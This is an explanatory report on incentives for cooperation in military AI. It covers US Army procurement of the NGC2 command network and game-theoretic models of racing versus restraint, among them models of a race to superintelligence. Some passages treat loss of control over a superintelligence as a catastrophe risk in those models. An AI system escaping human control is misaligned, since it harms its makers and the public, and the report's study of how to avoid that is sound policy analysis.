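# Designing incentives for cooperation rather than competition in military AI development

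## What cooperation in military AI means and how militaries obtain AI

Military AI is artificial intelligence built or adapted for armed forces. The term covers software that forecasts demand for spare parts or sorts intelligence reports, as well as software that proposes targets or steers a weapon without an operator. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), uses a narrower definition that includes only AI used to plan, prepare and conduct operations. It leaves out logistics, health services and personnel management because most of these support functions do not raise the same questions under international law. This definition suits legal analysis but is less useful for studying incentives, because the same companies often sell AI for both operations and support functions.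 Under either definition, militaries rarely buy AI as a separate item. One weapon system may contain several AI components, for instance to combine sensor data, recognise patterns or predict when a part will fail.

Most of the base technology now comes from commercial developers, meaning companies that build AI models or systems and may sell them to a military. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), industry accounts for over 90% of notable AI models, and the computing power behind such models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Few defence ministries could match that growth for their own use alone. In the United States, the dependence on industry also began before AI. In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, an opinion piece in favour of rebuilding public capacity, Toh and Mullins (2026) write that government planners dictated terms to industry during the Second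 World War, but that from the end of the 1970s the government outsourced more and more development and gave up its own capacity to build weapons and manage purchases. Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to extract targets and other intelligence from battlefield data, also relied on companies. Google, the main partner, withdrew a year after the launch, when thousands of its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over the contract. Palantir now owns the resulting Maven Smart System and licenses it to the military, although taxpayers paid for its development.

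Some start-ups are trying to build AI specifically for militaries. Jason Rathje of the company webAI told Washington Technology (*Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI*, 2026) that armed forces often need systems tuned to one task, such as maintenance or logistics planning, whereas general models depend on central cloud services and the most advanced chips. Rathje has an interest in saying so, and these start-ups are commercial developers too.

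### Four relationships

Cooperation here means joint development, shared safeguards or mutual restraint. Under mutual restraint, each party develops or uses less military AI than it could, on condition that the others do the same. Racing is the opposite of cooperation and means developing or fielding AI as fast as possible and cutting safeguards that would cause delay. What cooperation involves depends on who the parties are.

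Developers can cooperate with each other. The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) describes how Anduril, a maker of drones and battlefield software, leads work on a shared data layer for the Army's new command network, with Palantir and a smaller firm, Raft, supplying parts of it. Companies may well cooperate in this way to compete better. In 2024, for example, Palantir and Anduril began forming a consortium to challenge the established arms contractors.

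A developer can cooperate with its own state. In July 2025, the US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) engaged Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI workflows for national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). Each agreement was worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's dealings with the Pentagon later broke down over limits on how its AI could be used.

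States cooperate with allies on military technology, including AI. Australia pursues military AI partly through Pillar II of AUKUS, the technology-sharing part of its pact with the United Kingdom and the United States. A 2007 treaty with the United States also exempts specified defence goods from the standard export controls. According to Legis1's summary of an August 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditor of the US Congress, there were 303 international acquisition arrangements worth $64 billion between fiscal years 2021 and 2025, and both their number and value fell over the period.

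A state can also cooperate with a rival, usually through restraint. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement did not provide for inspections.

Successful cooperation among allies can worsen relations with rivals. The US "third offset" strategy of 2015 presented AI as a way for the United States and its allies to keep their edge over Russia and China, so a joint allied project with that aim gives Beijing a reason to speed up its own work. Chinese planners also target weak points such as the satellite and data links that connect US forces, so improving an allied network makes it a more valuable target.

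Agreements between developers can also protect or harm the military buyer. A joint commitment never to sell a model for fully autonomous weapons is a safeguard, but companies that agree on a minimum price, or on who bids for which contract, form a cartel at the military's expense. The two can look alike to the buyer because every supplier refuses the same thing, and competition law may apply to both. A developer's close ties to its own state also create problems abroad. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment could reconfigure the AI race* (Bego, 2026) finds that the growing entanglement of AI companies with governments and militaries has begun to worry other countries about depending on them, when many are already trying to build their own AI industries.

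### From a stated need to a fielded system

Goussac and Boulanin divide a typical military purchase into six phases:

1. assessing the operational need
2. specifying technical requirements
3. exploring suppliers and inviting bids
4. evaluating, negotiating and selecting
5. managing the contract and delivery
6. review

Militaries traditionally go through these phases in order, at a pace suited to aircraft. The F-35 fighter, for example, was an idea in the mid-1990s, and the first deliveries came in 2011. With AI, the phases overlap and repeat. The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a network that pools data from soldiers, sensors and vehicles and runs AI tools on it, is a good example because most of the steps are public.

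Government strategy and the budget limit what a military can buy. Within those limits, its requirements staff state what it needs. For NGC2, this was the job of Army Futures Command, which was then the Army's modernisation headquarters. It wrote a "characteristics of need" document instead of a fixed specification and kept revising it. DefenseScoop's *Army turning attention to AI for decision dominance* reported that by the third version, the Army was seeking AI tools to help commanders make sense of data. The Army also added lessons from a March 2025 field experiment, so testing was shaping the requirement before the main prototype award.

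The acquisition office that runs the Army's communications programmes was responsible for exploring suppliers. It held an industry day in September 2024, which Ryan (2024) describes in *Army emphasizes competition, invites feedback during Next Generation Command and Control*. The Army later opened a standing call for bids with periodic decision points.

In the selection phase, the acquisition office and the contracting command choose the supplier, and a specially authorised official signs the agreement. The U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025) reports an 11-month, $99.6 million agreement with Anduril's team to equip one division. That is just under the $100 million threshold above which a more senior official must justify such an agreement in writing. The U.S. Army's *Army announces additional competitive award for Next Generation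 Command and Control* reports a second prototype agreement, with a team led by Lockheed Martin, for another division.

During delivery, power shifts towards testers, security officials and the units using the system. Anduril said a prototype was working in a battlefield test eight weeks after the award. In September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote in an internal memo that the Army should treat it as "very high risk". According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025), Chiulli found that any authorised user could open all applications and data regardless of clearance, and that the system did not log what users did. One outside application had 25 high-severity flaws in its code. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot, Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in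 its own platform, and Chiulli's superior said the review had helped the Army to sort and reduce the risks. These replies may all be true, but the prototype was still demonstrated before it had basic access control, and it took an official with the authority to object to record this.

In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead the common data layer for the whole network, a month before the division-scale test in the Mojave Desert meant as the culmination of the prototype phase. After the test, the Army declared NGC2 ready to scale. Major General Patrick Ellis, whose division had used NGC2, said in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) that it was "functional but not optimized". Lawrence (2026) reported in *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* that the heat affected the hardware so badly that soldiers cooled it with T-shirts soaked in ice water.

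That October contract, which covers fielding, has a base period worth $162.8 million, about 9% of the maximum. The rest consists of options the Army can decline. McMiler (2026), in *Anduril Lands Up to $1.8B Army NGC2 Fielding Contract*, reports that the Army plans to equip all 11 divisions at two or three a year. The commander in charge of fielding said the timing depends on available resources, according to Ceder (2026), in *Timing to roll out US Army’s NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*. Those resources depend on the budget Congress approves.

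Users and outside auditors share the work of review. The users will spend the next year refining how they fight with the system. The auditors have limited information to work with. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) found that the Department of Defense could not tell how many of its prototype agreements had led to production, because it did not systematically track the standard contracts that followed them.

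### How an other transaction agreement differs from an ordinary contract

An ordinary US defence contract follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), a body of standard terms and procedures. An other transaction agreement, the form the Army used for both NGC2 prototypes, is exempt from the FAR, so the parties negotiate most of the terms, including intellectual property, data rights and payment milestones. These agreements are also exempt from the Competition in Contracting Act, although DAU's *Prototype Other Transactions*, a guide from the Pentagon's school for acquisition staff, advises officials to seek competition as far as practicable.

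The freedom has limits. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, a prototype agreement must meet at least one of four conditions:

- a company new to defence work, or a non-profit research institution, takes a significant part
- all the significant participants are small businesses or newcomers to defence
- sources outside the federal government pay at least a third of the cost
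- a senior official finds that exceptional circumstances justify the arrangement

For agreements above $100 million, the head of the contracting office must determine in writing that the agreement is essential to the project's success. Above $500 million, a higher official makes the decision, and Congress must have 30 days' notice. The largest reward is the later production work, which the military may award without a new competition if it picked the participants competitively and they completed the prototype. A developer therefore has good reason to bid low, or to hurry, at the prototype stage.

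Use of these agreements grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024, and in 2025 the administration made them the preferred route. Between 2021 and 2024, about half of the prototype money went through consortia, which are standing groups of companies and universities through which the government places work. Officials remain wary of using these agreements for large production runs. Of 18 weapon systems that GAO examined, 10 were to switch to standard contracts for production, partly so that the government could see the contractor's costs and avoid overpaying. GAO did not choose the 18 systems to represent all purchases.

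How a military obtains AI also determines whose terms come first. The comparison below follows procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman's analysis in Washington Technology, *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*

| Route | Where the terms start | Room for change |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial purchase (FAR Part 12) | The seller's usual terms, including its rules on acceptable use | The agency may ask for wider rights; the seller must agree, often for more money |
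| Order under a government-wide schedule | Terms that the General Services Administration, the central purchasing agency, has already negotiated | Little for the agency placing the order |
| Negotiated purchase (FAR Part 15) | Terms tailored to the purchase | Wide, but slow and heavy on procedure |
| Other transaction agreement | A blank sheet | Whatever the two sides can agree |

### Payoffs and the instruments that change them

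Game theory provides terms for analysing whether a rule will change anyone's behaviour. Suppose two friends have agreed to meet for coffee but forgot to say where, and neither can phone. Meeting at the pleasant café by the park is worth 3 to each of them, meeting at the dull one at the station is worth 1, and missing each other is worth 0. These numbers are payoffs, which measure what each party gets from a combination of choices, counting everything it cares about. A best reply is the choice that gives a party the highest payoff, given what the other does. If one friend goes to the station, the other's best reply is to go there too. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. This example has two equilibria, one where both friends go to the park and one where both go to the station. The friends can be stuck with the worse equilibrium because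 if only one of them switches to the park, that friend's payoff drops from 1 to 0.

If the park café gives a voucher worth 2 to anyone who comes in, going there alone is worth 2, which is better than meeting at the station, so the bad equilibrium disappears. A voucher worth half a point would not remove it. An incentive has to outweigh what a party gives up by moving first, and that amount depends on the pattern of payoffs. The two best-known patterns in arms racing are the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

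Four instruments can change incentives in military AI. Procurement rules, which legislatures and defence ministries control, change the payoffs of all developers that want to bid by determining who may compete and which bids win. Contract terms change the payoffs of one developer and its military customer, who control the terms jointly, within the law. Funding conditions change what developers or allied states gain from working together rather than alone, and are controlled by whoever provides the money, whether a legislature, a ministry or a joint fund. Exporting governments set export controls, which forbid the sale of a good or technology abroad or require a licence for it. These controls change the payoffs of home developers that want to sell the technology and of allies and rivals that want to obtain it.

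## Working out which kind of contest the parties are in

An incentive that ends one kind of contest can be useless in another, so a designer has to start by finding out what each party stands to gain or lose by racing. When two parties can each either race or hold back, there are four possible outcomes, and each side attaches a payoff to every one of them:

- racing alone, while the other side holds back
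- mutual restraint
- a mutual race
- restraint alone, while the other side races

The order of these payoffs matters more than their exact size, and two comparisons are enough to identify the game. The first is whether a side does better by racing or by holding back when the other side holds back. The second is which choice is better when the other side races.

| | Other side races: better to race | Other side races: better to hold back |
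|---|---|---|
| Other side holds back: better to race | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
| Other side holds back: better to hold back | Stag hunt | Restraint is best regardless |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. A mutual race is therefore the only equilibrium, even though both sides would prefer mutual restraint. If the parties meet only once, neither has much reason to trust the other's promise of restraint, because each gains by breaking its own. An incentive for restraint therefore has to change the payoffs.

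A stag hunt takes its name from two hunters who can catch a stag only together, although each can catch a hare alone. Each party does best by matching the other's restraint or racing, so both can end up racing although neither wants to. Some authors call this a trust dilemma or a coordination game. The parties mainly need good evidence about each other's intentions.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head toward each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but a collision is the worst result for both. In each equilibrium, one side races and the other gives way. The danger is that both commit to racing, each hoping the other will back down.

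If restraint is each party's best choice whatever the others do, the parties don't need an agreement to restrain themselves. The 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control may be an example. Neither president had much to gain from handing that decision to a machine, which would help explain why they could do without inspections.

### A worked example with a disaster loss

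Suppose that each side gets 5 from racing alone, 3 from mutual restraint, 1 from a mutual race and 0 from restraint while the other races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by racing whether the other shows restraint (5 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). Now suppose that racing can also cause a disaster that hurts both sides, such as an unintended war. If either side races, both sides' payoffs fall by the expected disaster loss, c, which is the probability of the disaster multiplied by the damage to each side. For example, a 10% chance of losing 25 gives c = 2.5.

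| Outcome | No disaster loss | Loss of c | c = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing alone | 5 | 5 − c | 2.5 |
| Mutual restraint | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Mutual race | 1 | 1 − c | −1.5 |
| Restraint alone | 0 | −c | −2.5 |

Racing alone beats mutual restraint when 5 − c is more than 3, that is, when c is below 2. Once c exceeds 2, the game becomes a stag hunt, because restraint is now the best reply to restraint, while racing is still the best reply to racing (1 − c is always more than −c).

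Each side's better choice now depends on how likely it thinks the other is to hold back. Call that probability p. At c = 2.5, holding back has an expected payoff of 3p − 2.5(1 − p), or 5.5p − 2.5. Racing has an expected payoff of 2.5p − 1.5(1 − p), or 4p − 1.5. Holding back is therefore better only if p is more than two-thirds. For any c above 2, the threshold is 1/(c − 1). It falls to one half at c = 3 and one fifth at c = 6, but never reaches zero.

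This is because the example assumes the same loss whether one side races or both do, so a side whose rival is already racing adds no danger by joining in. Suppose instead that each racer adds its own danger, so that each side loses c if one races and 2c if both do. Racing alone still stops being worthwhile at c = 2, but joining a race now stops being worthwhile at c = 1, because 1 − 2c then falls below −c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when c is below 1 and chicken when it is between 1 and 2. Above 2, restraint is best whatever the other side does. No value of c produces a stag hunt. The loss that matters to a party's decision is the extra loss its own racing would cause, given what the other side is doing.

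The two governments may also disagree about the size of the loss, c. In the original version of the example, a government that puts the loss at 1 gets 4 from racing alone and 3 from mutual restraint, so it races whatever its rival does. A rival that puts the loss at 2.5 would prefer mutual restraint. But because it can foresee that the first government will race, and does better by racing too, one government's low estimate of the loss is enough to make both race.

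### Models of a race to superintelligence

Most of the formal models concern a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most human mental work, or to superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability in nearly every field. In an early model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), each team chooses a level of precautions, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as its capability minus s, builds the AI first. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 in a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" towards its rivals if one of them succeeds.

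When no team knows how capable anyone is, the chance of disaster in equilibrium is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if that is negative. Here e is the enmity, n is the number of teams and µ is the range of capability among them, so a high µ means skill counts for more than risk-taking. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it rises to 80%, and with two teams and half the enmity it falls to zero. If two fully hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the chance rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close runner-up has reason to cut precautions. This complicates the common advice that rivals should be open with each other, though the model covers only openness about capabilities, not about whether rivals are keeping an agreement.

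Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the contest to build superintelligence is a stag hunt, because each state should prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. Like people who want the United States to race, they assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. But on these assumptions, a rival has reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A system that could defeat a great power's armed forces would also be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it, and even under control it would give a few people power over their own country.

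In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 and a mutual race is worth 1. The printed table gives 2 to a state that cooperates alone and 0 to the one that defects, which contradicts the text, so these two numbers are probably swapped. With them switched back, restraint is worthwhile if there is at least a one-in-nine chance that the other side will reciprocate. This is why they think verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough. The result depends on the large assumed gap between 10 for mutual restraint and 2 for defecting alone.

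Danger alone does not guarantee restraint. In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally fatal, it will build. Restraint becomes the safer choice only if its estimate for China falls below 10%, so the decision depends on what the United States believes about China.

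Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing have in mind and change one payoff at a time. They point out that only the ranking of the payoffs matters.

| Step in the argument | Racing alone | Mutual restraint | Mutual race | Restraint alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
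| A race makes catastrophe likelier | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Borderline |
| Cooperation, and perhaps deterrence, reduces the risks | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Stag hunt |

The argument about catastrophe does not change the game, because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum subtract the loss only from the payoff for a mutual race. They could also have lowered the payoff for racing alone, since a lone racer would run some of the same risks. The doubts about dominance have more effect. Rivals can steal a leading model or sabotage the project, and a small lead may not be enough to overpower anyone. But the stag hunt appears only in the last row, where the payoff for mutual restraint includes the benefits of agreed safety rules and verification, which states would have to set up first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also leave open whether a state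 should race if it is certain that its rival will, though they consider such certainty unrealistic.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), derives the condition that separates a prisoner's dilemma from a stag hunt. Two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated programme. The first to reach AGI receives A, and the other receives a smaller amount, B. At equal speed, each has a 50% chance of being first, but a country that stays at the baseline while the other accelerates has a lower chance, x. If either accelerates, both lose c. Before subtracting c, a country that accelerates against a baseline rival can therefore expect to gain (0.5 − x)(A − B). The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is greater than c, and in a stag hunt if it is smaller.

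With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, for example, the dividing line is at c = 2, as in the worked example above. Restraint can still require different amounts of trust in two contests that are the same game. At c = 2.5, it is now worthwhile only if the other side is 80% likely to reciprocate, because a country that holds back alone gives up 2 instead of 1.

In this model, chicken arises only under conditions that Abraham and colleagues consider unrealistic for AGI, such as a slower programme being more likely to finish first. This is because both countries lose the same amount, c, whether one or both accelerate, so c doesn't affect a country's best response to an accelerating rival. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if a second racer added to the risk. A later RAND paper, Root (2026), *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, extends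 a similar analysis to cumulative risks such as misuse and proliferation, which could create conditions for cooperation.

The models of a two-state race described so far treat the sides as equals. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop this assumption and use four variables:

- the capability gap between the frontrunner and the laggard
- the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing costs nothing) to 1 (the winner takes everything)
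- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, as a multiple of the value of a safe win
- technological uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build it

If a state pauses and still wins, there is no catastrophe. Racing makes a state faster, but if it wins, there is a 15% risk of catastrophe. The results fall into four "worlds". In Safe Harmony, both states pause. Trust is a stag hunt. In Preemption, which includes the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both states to race. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it will probably win anyway, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

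In Roussel and colleagues' model, the kind of contest depends partly on the ratio of a catastrophe's harm to the value of a safe win. If two states are equal, the winner takes everything and technological uncertainty is low (0.1 on the model's scale), preemption lasts until the ratio reaches about 1.6. From there to about 8.9 the states are in a stag hunt, and above that each pauses whatever the other does. If the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, the stag hunt begins at about 0.8. If one state leads by enough to win 88% of contests at equal safety, Subversion applies at ratios from about 1.4 to 3.6. Unlike Abraham and colleagues, Roussel and colleagues find a region where restraint is a state's best choice whatever its rival does, because a state that pauses can still win and so prevent the catastrophe that its rival's victory might have caused.

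The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of the chance of human extinction are around 5%, while between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. With a 5% risk, the stag hunt starts at a cost of about 2.9 instead of 1.6 under the same formulas, because a less dangerous race is worth running unless the catastrophe is very bad. The model also assumes that a safer race brings a smaller gain in speed. Without that assumption, the threshold would be about 6.8.

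### Whose estimate of disaster counts

In all the two-state models, the case for restraint depends on the loss from a disaster being large, and nobody has measured that loss. Governments may not agree on what to include in it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds the danger that an AI race could help turn a crisis in the Taiwan Strait into a war. A government that expected such a war anyway would not count it as a loss from racing.

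Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the same benefits and risks, and they list this among their model's limitations. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly perceive the danger. Over 30,000 people signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, 61% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos poll said that AI threatened humanity, and 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks that November. However, most of this evidence is from 2023 and 2024, and much of it concerns people who have no say in what a defence ministry buys. The US government's July 2025 AI plan is titled *Winning the Race*. Two members of the Roussel team also belong to the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter and now calls for a prohibition on superintelligence.

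### From superintelligence to drones and targeting software

The models may not apply to most military AI, because they assume a finish line and a large prize for crossing it first. A better drone gives a lead only until the other side copies it or finds a countermeasure, so both the prize and the shared disaster are likely to be smaller. Katzke and Futerman limit their own argument to superintelligence and suggest separate agreements for autonomous drones and automated cyberwarfare. They think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed because military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart.

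The victims also differ, because targeting software that fails when a military skips tests may kill that military's own soldiers, or civilians in the war zone, without harming the rival. If a loss d falls only on a side that races, the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 change. Racing alone is now worth 5 − d and a mutual race 1 − d, while mutual restraint stays at 3 and restraint alone at 0. If d is above 2, a government does best to test thoroughly, whatever its rival does. Civilian deaths count toward d only as far as the government cares about them.

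Officials can also misjudge d, or respond to other pressures. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, describes the V-22 Osprey, a tiltrotor aircraft. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition that later caused a crash in April 2000, killing 19 service members. The programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than finishing the tests. When the pressure comes from domestic budgets and deadlines, an agreement with a rival will not remove it, so procurement rules are a better place to start.

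Competition over speed in combat fits the models more closely. If one side lets machines fire without waiting for a person, the other side's operators may react too late. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made faster decisions, even bad ones. A side that holds back alone could lose, but if neither holds back, a war could escalate before political leaders can stop it. Whether this is a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends on how much each government fears that escalation. Scharre compares the problem to automated trading, which can make prices collapse within moments. Financial regulators respond by halting trading for a set time, but armed states have no regulator above them to impose a similar pause.

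### Whether there is an AI arms race

Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, argues that there is no AI arms race. He uses the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, under which an arms race occurs when two or more countries of roughly comparable strength increase their military spending abnormally fast because of their rivalry. Military spending normally grows 4 to 5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10% and sometimes by as much as 25%. The United States and China are arguably rivals of roughly comparable strength. But Bloomberg Government estimated US defence research on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of the defence budget, which Scharre considers far too little for an arms race.

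Wallace's definition is about growth, which is hard to infer from that share. If military AI spending started at 0.7% of the budget and doubled every year, it would add less than one percentage point to the whole budget's growth in the first year. After four years, it would equal about 11% of the original budget. A test of total military spending could therefore miss a contest in AI for several years.

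The US Army's command network, NGC2, provides some evidence for 2026, and its spending supports Scharre. Even if the Army takes up every option in its October contract, it will spend $1.8 billion over five years. That is $360 million a year, or about 0.05% of a $700 billion budget. The Army is also adopting the network gradually, at two or three divisions a year. But one American programme cannot show how fast all US military AI spending is growing, and Wallace's definition requires a rival's spending to be growing abnormally fast as well. Commercial investment can also improve military AI without appearing in a defence budget, and it can be large. Alibaba's chief executive announced AI investments of over $53 billion in 2025.

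Scharre describes the competition as a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure, and he warns of a "race to the bottom" on testing. The parties can face a prisoner's dilemma over safeguards even if spending is not growing abnormally. The Army demonstrated the NGC2 prototype before the system had basic access control, which fits Scharre's warning, but the public record does not show whether the cause was competition with China, the prospect of a production contract or an ordinary deadline.

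Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum made a related case about AGI in 2025. They saw no race yet, because governments were investing little in the most advanced models, researchers still moved between laboratories and countries, and anyone could download many of the leading models. Like Scharre, they worry that talk of a race could start one. In a stag hunt with c = 2.5, for example, a government should hold back if it thinks its rival is 70% likely to reciprocate, but it should race if a few belligerent speeches lower that estimate to 65%.

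### Questions for placing a real case

1. What exactly would each party stop doing? Shortening tests, removing human approval from strikes and buying more drones each have their own payoffs, and the same two states can be in a different game over each.
2. Who makes the decision, and what do they gain? A programme manager with a deadline or a company bidding for a contract may have quite different payoffs from the country as a whole.
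3. If the other side held back, how much would this side gain by racing alone? The answer depends on how long the lead would last, and on whether the party values being ahead for its own sake.
4. If the other side raced, what would this side lose by holding back? Losing a few months of development is very different from losing a battle.
5. What extra loss would this side's own racing cause, and who would bear it? The designer needs the party's own estimate here, and its spending on tests and safeguards is better evidence than its speeches.
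6. Do the answers differ between the sides? A laggard may race when the leader would gladly pause.
7. If the game is a stag hunt, how likely does each side think the other is to reciprocate, and how likely would it have to be?

The answers will often be too rough to identify the game. The safest first step is then an incentive that lowers the payoff from racing while the other party holds back. In a stag hunt, each party then needs less trust in the other to hold back. In chicken, a large enough reduction makes restraint the best choice whatever the other party does. In a prisoner's dilemma, a large enough reduction turns the game into a stag hunt, where the parties must still convince each other that they will hold back.

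## Working out when restraint can last

In a prisoner's dilemma that two sides play only once, neither has much reason to keep a promise of restraint. But rival states, and companies that bid against each other, usually meet repeatedly, so a side that breaks an agreement can lose the benefits of restraint for years. Restraint can last if that loss is bigger than the gain from cheating.

The condition uses three payoffs from the earlier example, which game theorists label with these letters:

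- T, the temptation, is the payoff from racing alone (5)
- R, the reward, is the payoff from mutual restraint (3)
- P, the punishment, is the payoff from a mutual race (1)

Suppose each side holds back until it sees the other race, and then races forever. This strategy is known as a grim trigger. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that a side gives to the next period's payoff relative to this period's. If both keep the agreement, each gets R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A side that cheats gets T once and P in every later period, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

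δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, this is 2/4, or 0.5, so each side must value the next period at least half as much as the present one.

The discount factor depends on how likely the contest is to continue, as well as on patience. A government that values next year's payoff at 95% of this year's, but sees a 20% chance each year that the contest will end, has a factor of 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. If both sides know which round will be the last, restraint fails in every round. Neither side has a reason to hold back in the last round, so neither has anything to lose by racing in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A designer should therefore avoid fixed end dates. Repetition will also do little to sustain restraint in a race to superintelligence if both sides think that the first to finish wins for good.

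### How slow detection raises the bar

The calculation above assumes that the other side discovers cheating after one period. If cheating goes unnoticed for k periods, the cheater gets T in each of them, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). The required discount factor is the k-th root of the earlier one. If detection takes four periods, it rises from 0.5 to about 0.84. The government with a discount factor of 0.76 would therefore keep the agreement if detection took two periods, but not if it took four.

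A designer can shorten the lag or change the payoffs. This table gives the required discount factor after some changes of similar size.

| Payoffs | Detection after 1 period | Detection after 4 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Original (5, 3, 1) | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Racing alone worth 4 instead of 5 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Mutual restraint worth 4 instead of 3 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Mutual race worth 0.5 instead of 1 | 0.44 | 0.82 |

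Halving the lag from four periods to two also lowers the required factor to 0.71, so in this example faster detection works as well as a reward of 1 for restraint, and the better choice is whichever costs less. The shared disaster loss c from the earlier example lowers the required factor too. With detection after one period, the factor is (2 − c)/4, which reaches zero at c = 2, where the game becomes a stag hunt.

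The grim trigger's weakness is that one false alarm ends the agreement for good. A milder rule is to race for a few periods after a breach and then return to restraint. With the original payoffs and detection after one period, two periods of racing are enough to deter cheating if δ is at least 0.62. One period is never enough, because the cheater gains 2 immediately and the later loss of 2 is discounted. The milder rule therefore requires more patience than the grim trigger, but it is probably the better choice where monitoring is unreliable.

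### A race against a safety threshold

In a repeated game of this kind, every period is the same. AI development is different because capabilities accumulate, so a side that cheats for a year may keep its lead. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes this accumulation in a model of two profit-maximising firms.

1. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds.
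2. A safety threshold, which stands for what safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.
3. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, a disaster may strike and end both firms' profits for good. The chance of this per unit of time is called the hazard. It may grow with the distance above the threshold, and it continues even if the firms pause.
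4. Until a disaster, each firm earns a flow of profit. An extra unit of its own capability raises that profit at rate α, and an extra unit of its rival's lowers it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain when they advance together. Development itself costs nothing.

Fudenberg and Koh focus on two patterns of behaviour. In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing profile, a firm that is behind races until it catches up, while the leader chooses the best moment to slow down and let it catch up. Once level, the firms race up to the threshold and then advance with it at speed g. If they are level but slightly above the threshold, they pause until it reaches them. If they are far above it, waiting isn't worthwhile, so they race.

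If two firms are level and exactly at the threshold, and the hazard above it is a constant λ, joint pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) times current profit to each firm, where r is the discount rate. Joint racing is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) times current profit, because profits grow faster but may end at any moment. With a growth advantage α − β of 0.2, a safety speed g of 0.5 and a discount rate of 0.3, pacing is worth 1/(0.3 − 0.1) = 5. Racing is worth 1/(0.1 + λ), which is also 5 at a hazard of 0.1. Below that hazard, racing is worth more (6.7 at 0.05).

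This is a collective comparison. It shows whether the firms are better off if both pace or if both race, but not what one firm would do when it can choose only its own speed. For that, Fudenberg and Koh derive two cutoffs:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the racing profile is an equilibrium, and firms that are level at the threshold cannot keep pacing forever.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
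- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

When the hazard varies with distance, the same cutoffs apply to the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable.

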